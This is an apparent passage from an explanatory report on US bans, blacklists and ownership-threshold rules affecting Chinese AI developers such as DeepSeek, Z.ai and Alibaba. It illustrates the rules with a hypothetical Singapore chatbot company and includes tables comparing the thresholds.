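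Congress has also ordered the president to report by December 2027 whether companies on the Pentagon's list qualify for a Treasury list that bars Americans from trading their shares, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). A Treasury listing would remove Alibaba and Baidu from the stock-market exception in the outbound investment rule.

### Bans on DeepSeek in government

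Several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices in 2025. Insurance Journal lists bans by Australia and Taiwan in February and by the Czech Republic in July. The Dutch government barred civil servants from using the app under a policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes, so its restriction depends on the provider's country. India's finance ministry included an American product, asking its staff to avoid ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek because either could expose confidential documents.

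The United States restricted government use of DeepSeek piecemeal during 2025. The Pentagon's information-systems agency blocked it in January, the Commerce Department told its staff in March not to use it, and Congress restricted it in intelligence systems late in the year, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

Congress went further for the Pentagon in Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal 2026. The section gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek, High-Flyer or companies associated with High-Flyer, and bars contractors from using it in their Pentagon work, according to a summary by ETO, a project that tracks AI laws. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the ban also covers AI systems domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or "subject to foreign influence or control".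 The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, such as for scientific research.

According to the law firm Freshfields, contractors have to investigate who built an AI system and who owns the developer. Freshfields describes High-Flyer as DeepSeek's parent, but High-Flyer is not among DeepSeek's registered shareholders. A ban limited to High-Flyer's subsidiaries might therefore have missed DeepSeek, but Congress named both companies.

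In late July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, and it published the order on 19 October. The order covers products from DeepSeek and its affiliates, as well as products that other companies developed with DeepSeek's models, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. The department gave three reasons, none of which concerned DeepSeek's shareholders: DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, Chinese authorities could access the data, and the models might contain malware or other weaknesses.

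The order covers software that its argument about data does not. For example, an agency may not buy an American company's help-desk software built on a DeepSeek model, even if the software runs on a server in Virginia and sends nothing to China. Only the concern about malware and weaknesses would apply to such software. The order would let the agency buy the same software if it were built on Moonshot's Kimi.

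A bill introduced in June 2025 would have barred federal agencies from using any AI controlled by foreign adversaries, according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025). In November 2026, Moolenaar and another House chairman were still recommending that Congress and the administration extend the restrictions beyond DeepSeek. This suggests that civilian agencies have no general ban on Chinese models.

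China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security, and the commerce ministry said the US ban on DeepSeek ignored what the two countries' leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*. Neither ministry addressed whether Chinese agencies obtain users' data from DeepSeek. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that the ban could not stop DeepSeek's models from spreading more widely, because anyone can download them.

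### The Entity List

The Commerce Department uses the Entity List to restrict exports to particular companies. Anyone sending a listed company American goods, software or technology covered by the export rules needs a licence. The department can list a company, with or without state shareholders, if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company has acted or is likely to act against American security or foreign policy.

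The US Commerce Department added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to its Entity List in January 2025 on the grounds that it advanced China's military modernisation through AI. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The listing mainly makes it harder for the company to get American chips. Since January 2026 the department has reviewed exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, but it would normally refuse exports to a company listed under a presumption of denial. The listing does not stop Americans from using Z.ai's chatbot or buying its shares in Hong Kong.

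DeepSeek was not on any American trade blacklist when the State Department official accused it of supporting China's military. In 2026, Just Security was still arguing that Commerce should list it, along with Moonshot and MiniMax. The failure to list DeepSeek is odd if the government has good evidence, because the legal standard for listing is low. The evidence may be weaker than the official implied. The administration may also have held off to protect its trade truce with China, as it has with the affiliates rule.

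### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon must publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. According to WilmerHale, a company can qualify if the Chinese military or certain other state bodies own or control it, if it is "affiliated with" one of them, or if it contributes to the defence industry through military-civil fusion. The definition sets no minimum ownership stake.

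The June 2026 update added 17 parent companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, and brought the total to 188 entities. It added none of the five independent laboratories, although nine lawmakers had asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to include DeepSeek.

In the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Pentagon explains each listing in a sentence or two. It lists China Mobile because SASAC, a central government agency, owns and controls the company. It describes Alibaba and Baidu only as "indirectly affiliated" with SASAC and affiliated with the industry ministry, without explaining what those affiliations consist of. The ministry oversees technology and industrial policy, so almost any large Chinese technology company has dealings with it.

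Alibaba replied that it was not a military company or part of any military-civil fusion strategy, and Baidu called the suggestion "entirely baseless".

A company can stay on the Pentagon's list even if a court disagrees with the Pentagon about who owns it. In September 2025, a federal judge rejected most of the Pentagon's reasons for listing the drone maker DJI and disagreed with its conclusions about the company's ownership. He still upheld the listing because he found enough evidence that DJI contributed to military-civil fusion, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Loses Its Lawsuit Against the Pentagon* (2025). DJI objected that the one remaining reason would apply to many companies the Pentagon has never listed.

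Alibaba and the drug-services company WuXi AppTec each sued in June 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). On 26 October a judge temporarily stopped the Pentagon from denying contracts to companies because they share lobbyists with Alibaba. Alibaba remains on the list while its main case continues, according to Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

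The list began mainly as a warning to American businesses but now has direct legal effects. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From 30 June 2027 it may not buy products or services that include any from these companies, with an exception for components.

Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom have invested in DeepSeek, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Their stakes are too small to show that they control DeepSeek, and Liang casts the votes for most of those stakes. The ban on contracts with listed companies and the companies they control therefore doesn't apply to DeepSeek through its investors. The Pentagon still can't buy from DeepSeek, because Section 1532 names it.

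### Rules with a percentage threshold

Some restrictions apply automatically once certain owners hold enough of a company. The strictest is a 2024 US law on data brokers, companies that sell personal data they did not collect directly from the people concerned. Since June 2024, brokers have been barred from providing even one American's sensitive data, such as health records or precise locations, to companies controlled by a foreign adversary. A company counts as controlled if owners based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea together hold at least 20% of it. The law also covers companies based in those countries and anyone acting under their direction.

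The Justice Department's bulk-data rule, in force since April 2025, covers more kinds of transaction but only larger quantities of data. It applies, for example, to health data on more than 10,000 Americans or precise location data from more than 1,000 devices. The rule sets no minimum for some data about the US government, such as locations near sensitive sites. It covers a foreign company if the company is organised in China or another country of concern, has its main place of business there, or is at least 50% owned by such countries or companies. The department can also designate a company by name.

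This rule can affect how Americans use a hosted chatbot. For example, a hospital could send 20,000 patients' records to DeepSeek's servers for summarising only if it met federal security requirements designed to keep suppliers covered by the rule, such as DeepSeek, from reading the data. A patient who types her own symptoms into DeepSeek's app doesn't break the bulk-data rule or the data-broker law.

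The Commerce Department's affiliates rule would extend export restrictions to any foreign company in which companies on the Entity List or certain other lists together own at least 50%. Stakes of 30% and 20% held by two companies on the Entity List would be enough, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. The rule is meant to stop a listed company from avoiding restrictions by buying through a new subsidiary. Just Security cites research by the firm Kharon that found some Chinese companies had set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

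Commerce published the affiliates rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November as part of the trade truce. It has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without changing the rule's text, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). If the rule returns, it could apply to the Singapore company that runs Z.ai's international chatbot, provided that Z.ai owns at least half of the company.

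In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell Claude, such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can compel these customers to share data or help intelligence services wherever they operate. Anthropic also wants to keep them from distilling its models, so the rule protects its business as well as American security. The policy's general wording covers any ownership structure that subjects a customer to control from China, whatever the percentage.

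| Measure | Ownership threshold | Other triggers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-broker law | 20% or more | Based or organised in China; under Chinese direction or control | In force since June 2024 |
| Bulk-data rule | 50% or more | Organised or mainly operating in China; named by the Justice Department | In force since April 2025 |
| Affiliates rule | 50% or more, counting only listed owners | None | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
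| Anthropic's rule | More than 50% | Ownership structure that gives control from China | Announced September 2025 |
| Section 1532 | No fixed percentage | Domicile in China; foreign influence or control; names DeepSeek and High-Flyer | In force since December 2025 |
| Pentagon's list | No minimum | State ownership, control or affiliation; military-civil fusion | Updated June 2026 |
| Entity List | None | Conduct or risk of conduct against American interests | Z.ai listed since January 2025 |
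| Homeland Security order | None | Names DeepSeek and its affiliates | Ordered July 2026 |

The ownership thresholds in the data rules matter mainly for foreign subsidiaries, joint ventures and start-ups with Chinese investors. They hardly affect the main Chinese companies that run the laboratories. DeepSeek, for example, would fall under both rules even if Americans owned every share, because it is organised and based in Hangzhou.

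### An invented company in Singapore

Merbau is a hypothetical chatbot company incorporated and based in Singapore. A Chinese technology group owns 30%, a Chinese state fund owns 15%, and Singaporean founders and investors own the other 55%. Neither Chinese shareholder is on the Entity List.

The technology group's 30% stake in Merbau exceeds the data-broker law's ownership threshold, so an American broker may not sell Merbau even one person's location history. But the bulk-data rule does not cover Merbau unless the Justice Department names it, because the two Chinese stakes total 45%, which is below that rule's threshold.

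Under the two rules, Merbau could buy location histories from the company that collected them, but not the same histories from a data broker. An American fitness app that sells location data collected from its own users is not a data broker under the 2024 law, so it could sell the data to Merbau. The bulk-data rule would require the app to make Merbau promise not to resell the data to Chinese companies, but Merbau could still use it.

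The affiliates rule would not cover Merbau even if Commerce reinstated it. Neither Chinese shareholder is on a relevant list, so their combined stake would count as zero. Anthropic's percentage test would not exclude Merbau either, though Anthropic could refuse it under the general wording if the technology group appointed most of Merbau's directors.

Under Section 1532, the Pentagon would have to look beyond the size of the stake and decide whether a 30% shareholder gives Merbau's AI "foreign influence or control". If that shareholder were Alibaba, the Pentagon would also have to decide whether Alibaba controlled Merbau, because its ban on contracts with listed companies also covers companies they control. Lawyers could reasonably disagree on both points.

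Small changes in the shareholding alter the results:

| Combined Chinese stake | Data-broker law | Bulk-data rule | Anthropic's percentage test | Affiliates rule, if restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | No | No | No | No |
| 45% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exactly 50% | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the owners are listed |
| 51% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the owners are listed |

Merbau could behave the same way whether the state fund owns 45% or 51% of it. Its staff, servers and managers could be the same, and the fund could have bought the extra shares from a retiring founder.

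Companies also structure deals to stay below ownership thresholds. The 2024 law that required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business used the same 20% ownership threshold as the data-broker law. When ByteDance and a group of investors set up a joint venture for that business in January 2026, ByteDance kept 19.9%.

### What ownership tests catch and what they miss

Percentage tests have advantages. An exporter or data broker can often check a shareholding in a registry, but would struggle to find out whether a founder is in contact with officials. A fixed number also gives the government less room to punish a company for political reasons than a word like "affiliated" does. The tests also catch restricted companies that buy through wholly owned subsidiaries, which is the simplest form of evasion.

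Restrictions based on ownership are poor at detecting control that does not come from owning shares. Suppose the Chinese group's 30% of Merbau carries ten votes a share and everyone else's shares carry one. The group then has about 81% of the votes with only a 30% economic stake. It could also control Merbau by contract without owning any shares, as an offshore parent controls a variable interest entity. The affiliates rule would not cover either arrangement because it depends on ownership alone. The data-broker law and Anthropic's rule also refer to control, so they might cover both, but somebody would first have to discover the arrangement.

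The opposite mistake occurs when Chinese investors are passive. Suppose Chinese pension funds supply all the money for a partnership that owns 51% of Merbau, but a Singaporean manager casts every vote. The bulk-data rule covers Merbau even though its Chinese investors can't direct it.

When a listed company owns another through a chain of companies, the size of its economic stake does not by itself determine whether the affiliates rule applies. The rule follows the Treasury's method for sanctions, under which a company is covered once restricted owners hold half of it, and its own holdings then count in full. If a listed company owns 50% of a holding company that owns 50% of Merbau, the rule covers Merbau, although the listed company's economic stake is only 25%. If it owns 49% of a holding company that owns all of Merbau, the rule does not apply, although its stake is almost twice as large.

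An ownership test also does little to stop customers who lie about who they are. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it says three laboratories gained access to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them run by resellers.

Who owns the developer of an open-weight model has almost no effect on how others can use it. The Chinese military can run DeepSeek's or Meta's published models without owning a share in either company or asking permission. An American company can run Kimi without giving Moonshot any data. Forcing DeepSeek or Moonshot to change shareholders would not change either situation. A buyer worried that a downloaded model will follow an attacker's instructions needs to test the model.

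For data, a better test than ownership is who can read it. The Justice Department's security requirements for such contracts are about access, so the hospital in the earlier example could use a Chinese supplier if it kept patients' records unreadable to that supplier. Under the same test, Merbau would have to show whether its Chinese shareholders can access users' conversations. Checking this is slower and more expensive than reading a shareholder register, and a company could change its passwords or staff the day after an inspection. A regulator might sensibly use the register to decide which companies to inspect first.
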